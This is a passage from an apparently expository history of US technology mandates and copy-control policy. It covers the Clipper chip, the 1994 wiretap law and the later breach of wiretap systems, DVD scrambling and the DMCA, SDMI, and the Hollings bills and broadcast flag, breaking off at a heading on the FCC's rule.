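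An agent who had recorded the call would first open this field with a key common to all the chips and read the serial number. The two agencies would then supply their halves of that chip's permanent key, which the agent could combine to unlock the conversation's key and decrypt the call. A chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field, so users could not simply leave the field out.

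The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, designed the encryption method, called Skipjack, and kept it secret. In the *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST explained that anyone who knew the method could build devices that used it without escrow. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, against 56 for the existing federal standard, so an eavesdropper would have about 17 million times as many keys to try. A panel of outside experts led by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, examined Skipjack and found no significant risk that it could be broken by a shortcut, but other cryptographers could not check this finding because the method was secret.

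Denning became the scheme's best-known defender. She and NIST's Miles Smid wrote in *Key Escrowing Today* that the scheme was meant to provide strong security for communications while allowing authorised government access.

### A voluntary standard with one large customer

The Clipper standard that NIST announced in February 1994 was voluntary, even for federal agencies. It mainly affected purchasing, because an agency could now specify escrowed encryption in a contract without first getting a waiver from the older standard. Officials hoped that large federal orders would make the chip common in the private market too.

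The government could also use the export rules. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so a firm needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Many manufacturers avoided making two versions of a product by selling the weaker, exportable one at home as well. The government offered easier export for products with escrowed keys.

AT&T was the first company to accept the Clipper system and the only one to produce a full product based on it. In 1992 it had announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone, without escrow. The government worried that criminals would use it, and persuaded AT&T to substitute the new chip in return for a large order. AT&T recalled the original models. According to a government briefing published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), the government planned to buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, probably with money from the Justice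 Department's seizures of criminal assets.

### Objections from makers and civil liberties groups

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and Kehl and colleagues report that only two were favourable. The opposition was less spontaneous than that count suggests, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. But a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip.

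Of the 22 industry organisations that commented, 19 objected that the government had not explained how the escrow system would operate, and 15 objected to the secret algorithm. Eight said the standard would make American computer companies less competitive abroad. NIST replied that firms could still make other encryption products, a weak answer for firms that wanted to export them, since the export rules still applied.

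Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted a guarantee that the government would not later ban other encryption. NIST said the administration would not propose such a law. The fear had some basis, because the FBI had argued in a classified 1992 report for a ban on encryption that the police could not read, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

In May 1993, 26 large computer companies criticised the plan's economics through their trade association. AT&T was a member, although it had agreed to sell the chip. Only one supplier made the chips, and the plan required special hardware when ordinary software was beginning to do the same job at almost no extra cost. Privacy groups gathered more than 50,000 signatures on a petition, and activists planned a boycott of AT&T.

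Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code whose keys the government held. Supporters could answer only that Clipper might become so common that criminals would use it without thinking. Clipper's value to the police therefore depended on the market share that the purchasing plan was supposed to create.

### A flaw and a failed product

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, reported a weakness in the chip's safeguards. A user could bypass the check on the access field and keep the strong encryption, and the government could not decrypt the call with its stored keys. NIST replied that its researchers had known this was possible but that it took substantial time and trouble, though Blaze thought the barrier was very low.

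Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's report the final blow. Blaze thinks it may have hastened the end, but that key escrow would have failed anyway because of the hardware's cost and the danger of keeping a large store of keys that eavesdroppers would want to steal. Opposition was already well established before he published.

NIST (1993) had promised "relatively inexpensive" devices, but AT&T's cost more than $1,000. Blaze reports in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought stayed unopened in storage for over ten years. If it bought all 9,000, it used fewer than 4,500 in that time. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them.

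### The terms of the wiretap law

Representative Don Edwards, who had sponsored levies on recorders in the 1980s, introduced the wiretap bill in August 1994. Both chambers passed it by voice vote in early October, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 25 October. The law imposes a technical mandate on telephone networks rather than on a product that households buy.

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires carriers to be able to do four things when they receive a court order or other lawful authorisation:

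- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without intercepting anyone else's;
- provide the numbers and signals that show where a call comes from and goes to;
- deliver both in a form that the government can send to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other people's calls.

An employee of the carrier must also act to start any interception on its premises, so the police cannot start one on their own. Makers of network equipment must supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

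The law limits the burden on the industry in several ways. Law enforcement agencies may not require a particular design or forbid a carrier to adopt a new service. The industry may write its own technical standards, and a carrier that follows them has complied with the law. This safe harbour is still in use, and the FCC's *Assistance capability requirements* (2014) lists J-STD-025 as an industry standard that satisfies the duty. If the industry writes no standard, or someone thinks its standard is deficient, the FCC can set one.

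Congress also authorised up to $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998 to pay carriers' costs. If the Attorney General did not agree to pay for changes to equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the law treated that equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. In that case the government could pay the extra cost or accept the equipment as it was.

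The duty does not cover private networks or information services, which include electronic messaging and stored data. Carriers also do not have to decrypt messages their customers have encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key. Kehl and colleagues say law enforcement accepted this clause under heavy pressure from privacy advocates. Congress thus left out of the wiretap law the power over encryption that Clipper was meant to provide.

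### Cost and delay

Carriers had four years to comply, until October 1998, but the payments and the standard both came late. Congress created the fund for paying carriers only in 1996 and barred spending from it until the Justice Department submitted a plan. The plan had to list the equipment to modify first and estimate how many wiretaps the police would need to run at once, county by county for ordinary telephone lines.

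The telephone industry finished J-STD-025 in December 1997. A carrier that installed a switch in 1996 therefore had no standard to follow when buying it, yet the switch was too new for the government to pay for automatically. Under the act, the absence of a standard did not excuse anyone from complying.

The FBI complained that the industry's standard gave police too little access, while privacy groups objected that it gave them too much, including access to the location of mobile phones. The FCC moved the deadline to June 2000 and in 1999 added six functions that the FBI had requested. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside four of them because the FCC had not properly considered cost and privacy, as the act required. The FCC restored them in 2002 with a fuller explanation. Letting the industry write the standard had helped make the law acceptable,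 but it postponed the argument about how much access the police would get.

The act required regular reports on what the government paid carriers and whether the payments were reasonable, but not on how secure the interception systems were.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of Verizon, AT&T and Lumen and obtained information from systems used for court-authorised wiretaps. According to Reuters' summary, published in The Nightly as *Chinese hackers breach US wiretap systems and broadband network*, the hackers might have had access for months. On 13 November the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that intruders linked to China had copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests".

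These statements do not establish that the wiretap systems let the intruders in. Officials said the campaign began with much broader aims, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). The intruders also stole call records and the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics. But a foreign intelligence service could use systems that gather the targets of court orders in one place to learn whom the United States was watching.

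The weakness extended beyond wiretapping. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government received a warning in 2022, about two years before these reports, that poor security in telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. The FCC adopted safeguards after the hacks and later withdrew them. In September 2026 senators from both parties proposed voluntary security practices with independent certification, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

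### Why one demand succeeded

Government money helped the wiretap law, but the government spent money on Clipper too. By placing an order, it persuaded AT&T to change a product, but it could not persuade AT&T's other customers to pay $1,000 for a telephone that the government could tap. Carriers did not face that problem under the wiretap law, because it applied to all of them and their subscribers could not switch to a competitor outside the law. In this respect, the wiretap law was easier for industry to accept, although it was more coercive.

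The two cases differ more clearly in who controlled the design. Clipper came with a secret algorithm, a single supplier and compulsory hardware, whereas the wiretap law left these choices to industry. Key escrow still failed after the government gave up most of its control over design. In July 1996 the government proposed letting trusted private firms hold the keys and working with industry on standards. Companies continued to resist, so the chip's design cannot have been their only objection.

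Carriers also had an older duty to help the police carry out wiretaps, and the 1994 act describes its purpose as making "clear" their duty to cooperate. That description understates the change, since building a network so that a tap will always work is a larger obligation than helping with a tap, and Congress is unlikely to have offered $500 million just to clarify a duty. Still, supporters could present the act as preserving an existing power, whereas no law had ever required people who bought encryption to leave a key with the government.

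Jarvis and Martin favour foreign sales as the explanation. They requested 55 interviews with people involved in the policy, and a little over a fifth agreed. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told them that Microsoft and other firms had argued that foreigners would not buy products to which the US government held the keys, and that nobody examined the claim closely. He thought that escrow with each customer's own government might have been acceptable. Richard George, another former NSA official, gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules and to public concern about privacy. The interviews were few, and mostly with people defending their own roles, so they cannot settle the question.

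Other evidence supports the foreign-sales explanation, at least for the later years. In October 1996 the government offered to let firms export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with recoverable keys. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on such products, and it grew to more than 50. They were willing to discuss escrow when it opened foreign markets. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, which made the promised markets less likely to open, and in 1999 the White House lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption. Only eight of the 22 industry organisations had raised competitiveness in 1993, so foreign sales are probably a better explanation of why escrow did not recover than of why Clipper was unpopular from the start.

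American telephone carriers, by contrast, sold their service mainly at home. Software and computer makers had the most to lose abroad, but the wiretap law largely excluded them because it exempted information services. The recording act of 1992 had avoided the computer industry's opposition in much the same way.

Distrust of the technology helps explain the reaction to Clipper, since the public could not inspect the algorithm and the government would hold the keys. But that distrust is a poor guide to which system was more dangerous. Critics warned that a store of keys would attract spies, as Nvidia now argues about tracking in AI chips, but the government abandoned the store before many people depended on it. Congress approved the wiretap systems with much less resistance, and foreign intruders gained access to them thirty years later.

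## DVD: copy control by private licence, 1996 to 2001

Hollywood studios first sought a statute requiring copy control in DVD players, but the computer industry blocked it. Manufacturers remained free to leave the control out, but they installed it worldwide because a player without it could not show the studios' films. Buyers had also been free to ignore the Clipper chip, and almost all of them did.

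### The draft act of 1996

A DVD holds a whole film in digital form. In early 1996 several electronics companies were preparing to sell players, which they hoped would replace the video recorder, and computer makers saw DVD drives as a way into home entertainment. The studios feared that owners would make perfect copies, so they would not release films on DVD without copy protection.

The studios' trade body and the electronics makers' association agreed on a bill, usually known as the Digital Video Recording Act. Tech Monitor reported that it would have required a copy control in digital video recorders but no levy. Its encoding rules would have let viewers keep recording broadcasts and basic cable channels and copy programmes on subscription channels, but would have let rights holders block the copying of pay-per-view films. *An overview of multimedia content protection in consumer electronics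 devices* (Eskicioglu and Delp, 2001) reports that the draft also aimed to prohibit certain copyright suits, so makers would have received a liability shield.

The bargain resembled the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but it had no royalties and it included computers. The new bill would have required every device that could record films digitally to check whatever it received for a few bits of copy-control information and comply with them.

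According to Marks and Turnbull's *Technical Protection Measures* (1999), the computer companies immediately and unanimously rejected the bill. Marks was a lawyer at Time Warner and Turnbull represented the electronics maker Matsushita, so both knew the talks from the side that had drafted the bill. The computer companies said that the government should not design computers, that the checks would cripple their products, and that the control was too weak to be worth the trouble.

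Rhett Dawson, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, explained these objections at a 1999 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Commerce's *WIPO One Year Later* (1999). He said a computer would have had to search every file for the bits, including spreadsheets and letters, which could have slowed it by as much as 50 per cent. The film itself would not have been scrambled, so a program could copy it by ignoring the bits, even by accident. Dawson cited no test for the 50 per cent figure, and his members stood to benefit from a high estimate. His point about ignoring the bits was stronger, because computers were already ignoring the similar code that limited copying in digital audio recorders.

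The sponsors wanted to settle these disagreements before going to Congress, and they never submitted the bill. *Hollywood Vs. Compaq in Video Disk Spat* (Washington Technology, September 1996) reported that computer firms had "derailed" it over the summer. Joe Tasker, a lobbyist for the computer maker Compaq, complained that the bill was not designed with computers in mind.

### The working group

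The three industries formed two committees in April, with some participation from the record companies. The policy committee made no real progress on a bill. The technical committee, the Copy Protection Technical Working Group, met nearly every week from early May to mid-July. It had no power to adopt a standard or bind anyone.

The computer firms insisted that any system begin by encrypting the film. Electronics makers resisted at first, because encryption would make their players more complex and expensive. Then Matsushita and Toshiba proposed a scrambling method designed for DVD, with the rules against copying written into the licence for using it.

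This proposal also threatened to slow computers. Matsushita and Toshiba had designed it for special chips, and running it in software would have used almost all of a standard personal computer's processing power. Computer firms had fought the bill over a smaller estimated burden, but they helped to reduce this one. Several signed confidentiality agreements to study the method, and IBM proposed a change that greatly reduced the load. The firms responded differently partly because the scrambling would burden a computer only while its owner was watching a film, whereas the bill would have burdened every computer all the time.

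In September 1996 Tom Polgar, a lobbyist for the media company Viacom, still saw only a "slim possibility" of agreement that year. On 29 October the Copyright Protection Technical Working Group (1996), as its press release called it, announced provisional agreement on the method that became known as the Content Scramble System (CSS). Matsushita issued a first, interim licence within days of the final consensus.

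### How the keys carried the rules

The factory scrambles the film before pressing the disc. A player needs secret keys to unscramble it, and only firms that sign the licence receive them. In a computer, the disc drive and the playback software or hardware check that each other is authorised before the drive sends the scrambled film.

Scrambling thus reverses the effect of doing nothing. A recorder that ignores a copy-control mark records normally, but a player that ignores scrambling shows no film. Marks and Turnbull stress that no device can unscramble a film "by accident", so a maker cannot avoid the licence by doing nothing. In the late 1990s its terms required makers to:

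- keep the unscrambled film, in its compressed form, away from any part of a computer where the user could copy it;
- leave out digital video outputs until the industries agreed on a protected connection;
- add Macrovision's signal, which spoils copies made on video recorders, to the ordinary television output;
- refuse to play a scrambled film from a recordable disc;
- obey the disc's region code;
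- make these protections hard for users to defeat.

The licence allowed unprotected connections to computer monitors, because such connections were already too common to change.

Region codes controlled where a disc could be played and had little to do with home copying. They divide the world into six main regions, and a player sold for one will not normally play a disc coded only for another, so someone who bought a disc legally abroad might be unable to watch it at home. Studios released films in different countries at different times and did not want imported discs to compete with cinemas. Marks (2000), in *Post-hearing Submission of Time Warner Inc*, gave the Copyright Office another reason, which was that studios often sold the rights in each country to a different company. He added that a studio could code a disc for several regions or all of them, and that Indian producers usually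 chose all. Warner had released more than 100 titles for more than one region but none for all. The studios might have found it hard to persuade Congress to require region codes, but they could obtain them as a term of the licence.

The licence was free apart from a small administrative fee. Its owners planned to hand it to the DVD Copy Control Association, a body run by licensees from all three industries. Studios could sue to stop a licensee from selling players that broke the rules, but they could not claim damages. Makers of audio recorders had accepted a copy control under the 1992 act in return for protection from suits, whereas makers of DVD players accepted one, and gave the studios a new right to sue them, in return for films on DVD.

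### Why withholding films worked

The draft act would have imposed a duty on every computer maker, whether or not its customers watched films. Computer firms could oppose the bill together, and it had little chance of passing without their consent. With a licence, there was no bill to block. Each firm had to decide for itself whether to sign, and one that refused would sell computers that could not play films while its competitors' computers could.

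Delay was costly for the studios too. Washington Technology reported that all three industries would lose revenue if DVD sold slowly. But the studios were already earning money from videocassettes, while the electronics companies needed films to sell their new players. The studios also did not ask for perfect protection. Polgar said that some copying was inevitable and that the aim was to delay widespread piracy until a film had finished its run in cinemas.

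The timing also helped, because nobody yet owned a DVD player and the industries could build scrambling into every machine from the start. Record companies could not do the same with compact discs, because people already owned players that could not play scrambled ones.

Marks and Turnbull emphasise that the system was voluntary. They cite DIVX, a rival system backed by the retailer Circuit City, as evidence that other protections could reach the market. The system was legally voluntary, but a manufacturer that wanted its machines to play the major studios' ordinary DVDs had little choice. The voluntary approach probably carried less antitrust risk than an agreement to keep unrestricted machines off the market, because the group only discussed proposals and the licence was open to all on the same terms.

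### What the law of 1998 added

An unlicensed firm that worked out how to unscramble the discs could sell a player without any of the restrictions. The working group therefore announced in October 1996 that the industries would ask Congress to ban circumvention. Marks and Turnbull argue that without such a ban, honest makers would have little reason to sign the licence and the arrangement would collapse.

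Congress passed the ban in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Herman and Gandy's *Catch 1201* divides the act's anti-circumvention section, 1201, into three prohibitions. The first forbids people to bypass a control on access to a work. The second forbids supplying tools for bypassing access controls, and the third forbids supplying tools for bypassing copy controls. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for circumvention. Congress did not forbid individuals to bypass a control that limits only copying.

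Senator Ashcroft wrote section 1201(c)(3), often called the no-mandate clause. Under it, device makers other than makers of analog video recorders need not design their products to respond to any particular technical measure, provided that the products are not otherwise illegal circumvention tools. A computer maker may therefore ignore a "do not copy" mark, but nobody may sell an unlicensed program designed to unscramble DVDs. The law thus protected the freedom that computer firms had defended in 1996 and gave the studios a reason to prefer scrambling to marks.

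Supporters of the law overstated what two 1996 copyright treaties required when they said the United States needed it to comply. In a hearing, Representative Rick Boucher asked Bruce Lehman, the patent commissioner and the bill's leading advocate, whether banning only acts of circumvention would be enough. Lehman said yes, but thought such a law would invite worldwide piracy. Marks and Turnbull argue on practical grounds for banning tools as well, because people bypass controls at home, where nobody can or should monitor them, and most would not do so without a ready-made device.

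Herman and Gandy count 34 witnesses for industry and education in the two main House hearings, and at most three for the wider public. Ordinary consumers did not testify. Outside the section on analog recorders, the law contains no encoding rules, although Turnbull had said in the working group's 1996 announcement that legislation should protect customary home recording. Fair use is no defence to the circumvention bans, so a teacher who unscrambled a DVD to show a short clip could break the law even if showing the clip was lawful. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and gave film professors one in 2006.

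### A licence that limited the studios

The scrambling protected a film only until the player unscrambled it, so the industries also needed a protected digital connection from the player to televisions and recorders. In February 1998 Intel, Sony, Matsushita, Toshiba and Hitachi proposed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Agree on Digital Anti-Piracy Technology*. The connected devices would identify each other by an electronic "handshake" before one sent the other an encrypted film.

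Device makers owned this technology, so they could set conditions for the studios. Their draft licence adopted the encoding rules from the failed act of 1996. It let studios forbid all copying of DVDs and pay-per-view films, but required them to allow one copy from premium channels and unlimited copying of free broadcasts and basic cable.

In 1999 the studios objected to the content-protection scheme. They wanted to decide for themselves what people could copy, including broadcasts, and to prevent retransmission over the internet (Yoshida and Leopold, 1999, *Hollywood Objections Threaten Content-Protection Scheme*). Some also wanted computers to lower the picture quality on analog monitors, whose connections had no protection. Michael Moradzadeh of Intel said it would be hard to tell customers to give up three-quarters of the high-definition picture they had paid for because of a hypothetical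 risk.

At the 1999 hearing Boucher described the difficulty facing recorder makers. If their machines responded to the new system and the studios marked everything, the record button would be useless. If the machines did not respond, makers feared a court might treat them as circumvention devices, despite the no-mandate clause. Boucher proposed extending the 1998 encoding rules for analog recorders to digital ones. Dawson hoped Congress would not need to intervene. In July 2001 Warner and Sony's film studio signed the licence, but the dispute over free broadcasts continued and led to proposals for a broadcast flag.

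### The break of 1999

In autumn 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on a website in Norway, which then had no anti-circumvention law. It removed the scrambling and left an unprotected copy of the film on a computer's hard drive. Marks and Turnbull blamed the breach on one licensee, whose software player had protected the system's secrets poorly. The industry could not replace the scrambling without making new discs unplayable on existing players.

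DeCSS's defenders said that people needed it to watch their own DVDs on Linux, a free operating system. Marks replied that the program at first ran only on Windows, and that two licensees had since developed players for Linux. The defenders answered that Linux could not yet read the discs' file format when DeCSS was written. The licence did fit badly with free software in one respect, because programmers who publish all their code cannot keep the keys in it secret.

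The studios sued several people who had posted DeCSS, including Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. A federal court in New York held in *Universal v. Reimerdes* in August 2000 that CSS was an access control and DeCSS an illegal tool for bypassing it. The court forbade Corley to post the program or knowingly link to it. It also held that a circumvention tool could be illegal even if it had substantial lawful uses, so the Betamax ruling did not protect DeCSS. An appeals court upheld the decision in November 2001. It accepted that computer code is speech, but said the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

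Other courts were less helpful to the industry. In 2003 Norwegian courts twice acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who had released the program as a teenager and had used it on discs he had bought. In 2004 a California court refused to bar people from posting the program online, because it had already spread too widely to be a trade secret.

After the break, CSS no longer stopped anyone willing to look for the program. The industry lost confidence in the method, and the companies developing an audio version of DVD dropped a plan to use a variant of it. But the stated aim had only been to "keep honest people honest" by making copying difficult for ordinary consumers. Studios kept releasing films on scrambled discs, and Marks wrote in June 2000 that consumers had embraced the format enthusiastically. Marks was arguing against exemptions from the law, so he had reason to stress the format's success,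 and strong sales do not show how much copying CSS prevented.

The licence stayed effective longer than the scrambling because it still bound the makers of ordinary players. In 2009 a federal court stopped RealNetworks, a licensee, from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard drive. Established companies could not build copying software into their products, although buyers could still find it on the internet.

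Some makers had produced players whose region setting was easy to change, and many owners ignored region codes in 1998 and early 1999, before DeCSS existed. Compliance improved when licensees gave the requirement more attention and more discs became available outside North America.

### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

The record companies tried a similar approach with music. In late 1998, as MP3 files spread online and the Rio player lawsuit continued, they and their trade associations founded the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI). Companies paid $10,000 to join, and about 150 had done so by late 1999. The group decided by "substantial consensus" among the affected industries.

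Its first standard, for portable players, appeared in July 1999. Players that followed it would accept any music file, including unauthorised MP3s, but encrypt it and restrict where it could go. They would also check for a watermark, a code hidden in the sound. Later, new releases would carry a watermark signalling the start of a second phase. Owners would then have to upgrade their players to hear those releases, though they could decline and keep using the music they had. The watermark licence required record companies to let buyers make at least one copy.

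The group planned to finish the second-phase standard by April 2000. In September 2000 it offered prizes of up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat the technologies it was considering. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and colleagues reported that they had removed all four proposed watermarks. In April 2001, when they were about to present their results at a conference, they received a letter on the group's behalf warning that publication could expose them to legal action under the 1998 act. They withdrew the paper, sued for the right to publish it, and presented it that August after the record industry said it would not sue.

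Peter Harter of EMusic, an online music shop, had predicted this problem at the 1999 hearing. He said companies could use the circumvention bans to discourage researchers from testing a weak system before the industry committed to it. A decade earlier, the record companies had agreed to a government test of Copycode and abandoned the system when it failed.

In May 2001 SDMI announced that its members could not agree on any combination of technologies for the second phase. It suspended its work and never resumed. The broken watermarks hurt the project but cannot fully explain its failure, because DVD scrambling stayed in use after a more damaging break.

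The larger difference was that record companies could not limit their music to devices that used the new control. People already owned large collections of unprotected compact discs, which a computer could turn into MP3 files, and a player that ignored SDMI could play those files. The Rio ruling of 1999 had freed such players from the 1992 act, and under the no-mandate clause their makers did not have to build them to detect watermarks. EMusic sold songs as MP3s for 99 cents, and Harter said it chose the format because most consumers already used it.

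The record companies could not afford to withhold new music until makers adopted a new standard, as the studios had withheld films, because they depended on income from compact discs. Hilary Rosen, president of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the 1999 hearing that record companies and artists still made 98 per cent of their sales through traditional shops. Those shops sold mainly compact discs.

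## Computers and digital television: two defeated mandates, 2001 to 2005

The DVD licence gave studios no control over films already circulating unscrambled on the internet, or over free television, which American stations broadcast unencrypted. Between 2001 and 2005 the studios sought two mandates to cover these gaps. The broad one, covering computers, failed in the Senate, and a court struck down the narrower one, covering television receivers.

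### A mandate before an agreement

By August 2001, Ernest Hollings, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Republican Ted Stevens had drafted a bill, the *Security Systems Standards and Certification Act* (U.S. Senate, 2001). It would have given device makers and copyright owners 12 months, with a possible six more, to agree on security standards. The Secretary of Commerce would then turn their agreement into regulations, or write the standards if they failed to agree. After that, nobody could make or import a covered device without the approved technology.

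The recording act of 1992 began with a deal that the industries took to Congress. Hollings wanted Congress to impose the duty first and let the industries settle its terms afterwards. When computer firms rejected the studios' bill in 1996, no law passed. Under the Hollings draft, a refusal would have led to a government standard, so the studios had less reason to compromise. The Home Recording Rights Coalition, the device makers' lobby since the Betamax case, complained that the draft set no limit on what copyright owners could demand.

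The committee planned a hearing for October 2001 but postponed it after strong public opposition, according to *Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA)*, by the digital rights group EFF. Hollings introduced a revised bill, S. 2048, on 21 March 2002, with Stevens and four Democrats as co-sponsors. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002), met some of the objections. Consumer groups would join the talks, and the FCC would replace the Commerce Secretary. The encoding rules would have to take account of fair use, and viewers could make home copies from premium channels as well as free ones. A rights holder who broke these rules would owe $200 to $2,500 for each violation. If the talks failed, a government standard could take effect about three years after the bill became law.

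### Which devices the bill covered

The 2001 draft covered any "interactive digital device", meaning any machine or software whose primary purpose was to store, process, transmit or copy digital information. The coalition said this would include most wristwatches and microwave ovens. The microwave is a doubtful example, since its primary purpose is heating food, but computers plainly qualified.

The 2002 bill dropped the test of primary purpose. It covered any hardware or software that could do one of the following:

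- reproduce copyrighted works in digital form;
- turn digital works into images or sounds that people can see or hear;
- retrieve digital works and pass them to something that displays or plays them.

Read literally, the Hollings bill covered a word processor that could save a copy of a magazine article. The 1992 act excluded computers on the basis of their main purpose, whereas the Hollings bill covered any device that could make copies.

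### What the two sides said it would cost

The Senate Commerce Committee had held its hearing on 28 February 2002, three weeks before Hollings introduced the bill (*Protecting Content in a Digital Age*, printed 2006). Disney's chairman, Michael Eisner, cited an estimate that people downloaded more than 350,000 pirated films a day. He said he could not fathom how an 80-cent chip would impede innovation. Hollings and Eisner both pointed out that Congress had already imposed design rules on television sets and video recorders.

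Leslie Vadasz, an executive vice president of the chip maker Intel, objected more to government involvement in design than to the price of a chip. He said Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing each microprocessor, and that its success depended on choosing features and reaching the market quickly. A regulatory process, he argued, would slow those decisions and cause "irreparable damage". He contrasted the $600 billion that Americans spent on information technology in 2000 with a film industry of about $35 billion. The first figure is total spending and the second is the industry's contribution to national output, so they are not directly comparable, but the difference in size was real. Eisner gave no source for the 80 cents, and Vadasz did not estimate the cost of delay.

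Eisner asked Vadasz whether technology could stop people from copying a film that was already online without protection, and Vadasz said no. He explained why in a letter to the committee that evening, which McCullagh (2002) reproduced in *Intel VP, bruised in hearing, dashes off letter to Senate*. A computer cannot distinguish an unprotected film from a home movie, because the film carries no mark for a chip to detect. Eisner had said he would accept 90 per cent protection, but most of the pirated films he was complaining about carried no mark, and a computer that blocked every unmarked file would also block its owner's home movies. Mike Godwin, a lawyer who attended the hearing, thought the studios' aim would require labelling all copyrighted works and redesigning every digital tool to look for the labels, and that few of the speakers seemed to realise this.

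Device makers were divided. Robert Perry of Mitsubishi, speaking for the coalition, said it would consider supporting a mandate only if private standards and licences could not solve the problem, the technology was known, the duty was as narrow as possible, and consumers kept their customary uses. The video recorder mandate of 1998 had met these conditions reasonably well. The Hollings bill could not meet them because it did not name a technology. Thomson, which made RCA televisions, was willing to accept a government standard if private talks failed. It also owned Technicolor, which served the film studios, so it had interests on both sides.

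### How the bill died

The day before the hearing, the heads of nine technology companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Motorola and Intel, had asked the studios in a letter to work with them on private solutions, according to McCullagh (2002) in *Tech CEOs oppose SSSCA, tell Hollywood to try "market solutions"*. Hollings took the letter as proof that they could solve the problem. At the hearing, Democrats favored intervention much more than Republicans did, according to McCullagh and Zarate (2002) in *Senate Democrats love SSSCA*.

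The decisive opponent was Patrick Leahy, a Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, which Hollings acknowledged had jurisdiction over copyright law. At his own hearing on 14 March, Leahy (2002) praised the industries' progress on technical protection and warned about problems with legislated mandates. He ruled out copyright legislation that year and sided with the technology companies, according to Next TV's *Leahy*. The Congressional Record's index to the 2002 debates, *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*, lists the bill only on the day Hollings introduced it. The bill expired with that Congress.

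### How the broadcast flag worked

The studios' case was narrower for digital television. Cable and satellite companies encrypted their signals and could impose conditions on the makers of receivers, but over-the-air stations could not. Peter Chernin, president of the media company News Corporation, told the Senate that without protection, studios might keep their best programmes for secure channels. He proposed a broadcast flag, a short code in the digital signal marking programmes that receivers should keep off the internet.

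Like the copy-control bits in the 1996 draft bill, the flag needed a mandate because it had no effect in a machine that ignored it. A receiver that obeyed it could still send the programme to analog outputs, but to digital outputs only if they used an approved protection technology. HDTV Magazine's *2005 HDTV Report Part 18 Content Protection* (2005) explains that viewers could still record programmes because the flag did not restrict copying itself. This made it less objectionable than a true copy control.

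Analog outputs were a serious gap. The Senate hearing record includes a Time magazine article about a 21-year-old who recorded episodes of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* with an inexpensive video card connected to his TV cable. He passed the files to a friend, who put them online, and the sites he supplied had as many as 1,500 downloads a week. A flag that left analog outputs open would not have stopped someone like him, and a single recording could supply everyone else.

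### The discussion group of 2002

Chernin wanted the five companies behind the protected digital connection for DVD players to require their licensees to obey the flag, and Congress to then require the same of everyone else. The companies refused. By his account, they feared antitrust trouble and thought the requirement would put off potential licensees.

The matter moved to the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group, set up under the Copy Protection Technical Working Group, which had produced the DVD system. According to the MPAA, the studios' trade body, the new group was to review a proposal that the studios and the five companies had developed. It had three chairmen, one each from the film, electronics and computer industries. About 230 people took part, according to Next TV's *Raising the flag on copy protection*.

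In their report of 3 June 2002, the chairmen of the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group claimed "substantial agreement" on the flag and on the requirements for devices. They called the flag "technically sufficient" for marking protected programmes. Agreement was strongest on the flag itself, which was already part of a published television standard. But the group's draft rules, *Requirements for the Protection of Unencrypted Digital Terrestrial Broadcast Content* (2002), still had brackets around the words limiting the restriction to redistribution outside the home. Without those words, the flag might restrict how people sent programmes between their own devices.

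The comments attached to the report showed much wider disagreement. The television makers Philips, Thomson and Zenith complained that the chairmen had overstated the agreement and understated the dissent. In a marked-up version of the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group's report, they asked for an open and accountable forum to settle the policy questions. The Free Software Foundation and Mark Cuban, founder of the high-definition channel HDNet, supported another dissent, EFF's *Comments on the Final Report of the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group* (2002).

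Free software was a particular problem because anyone can edit its code and remove the check for the flag. Brad Kuhn of the Free Software Foundation wrote in *"Broadcast Protection" discussion group flustered by public outcry* that the rules would effectively forbid free programs from decoding high-definition television.

The studios had hoped the report would lead to legislation, but the House committee chairman's spokesman told Next TV that it contained "an awful lot of dissenting opinions" for a supposed consensus (*Copy-protection report issued*).

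### The FCC's rule

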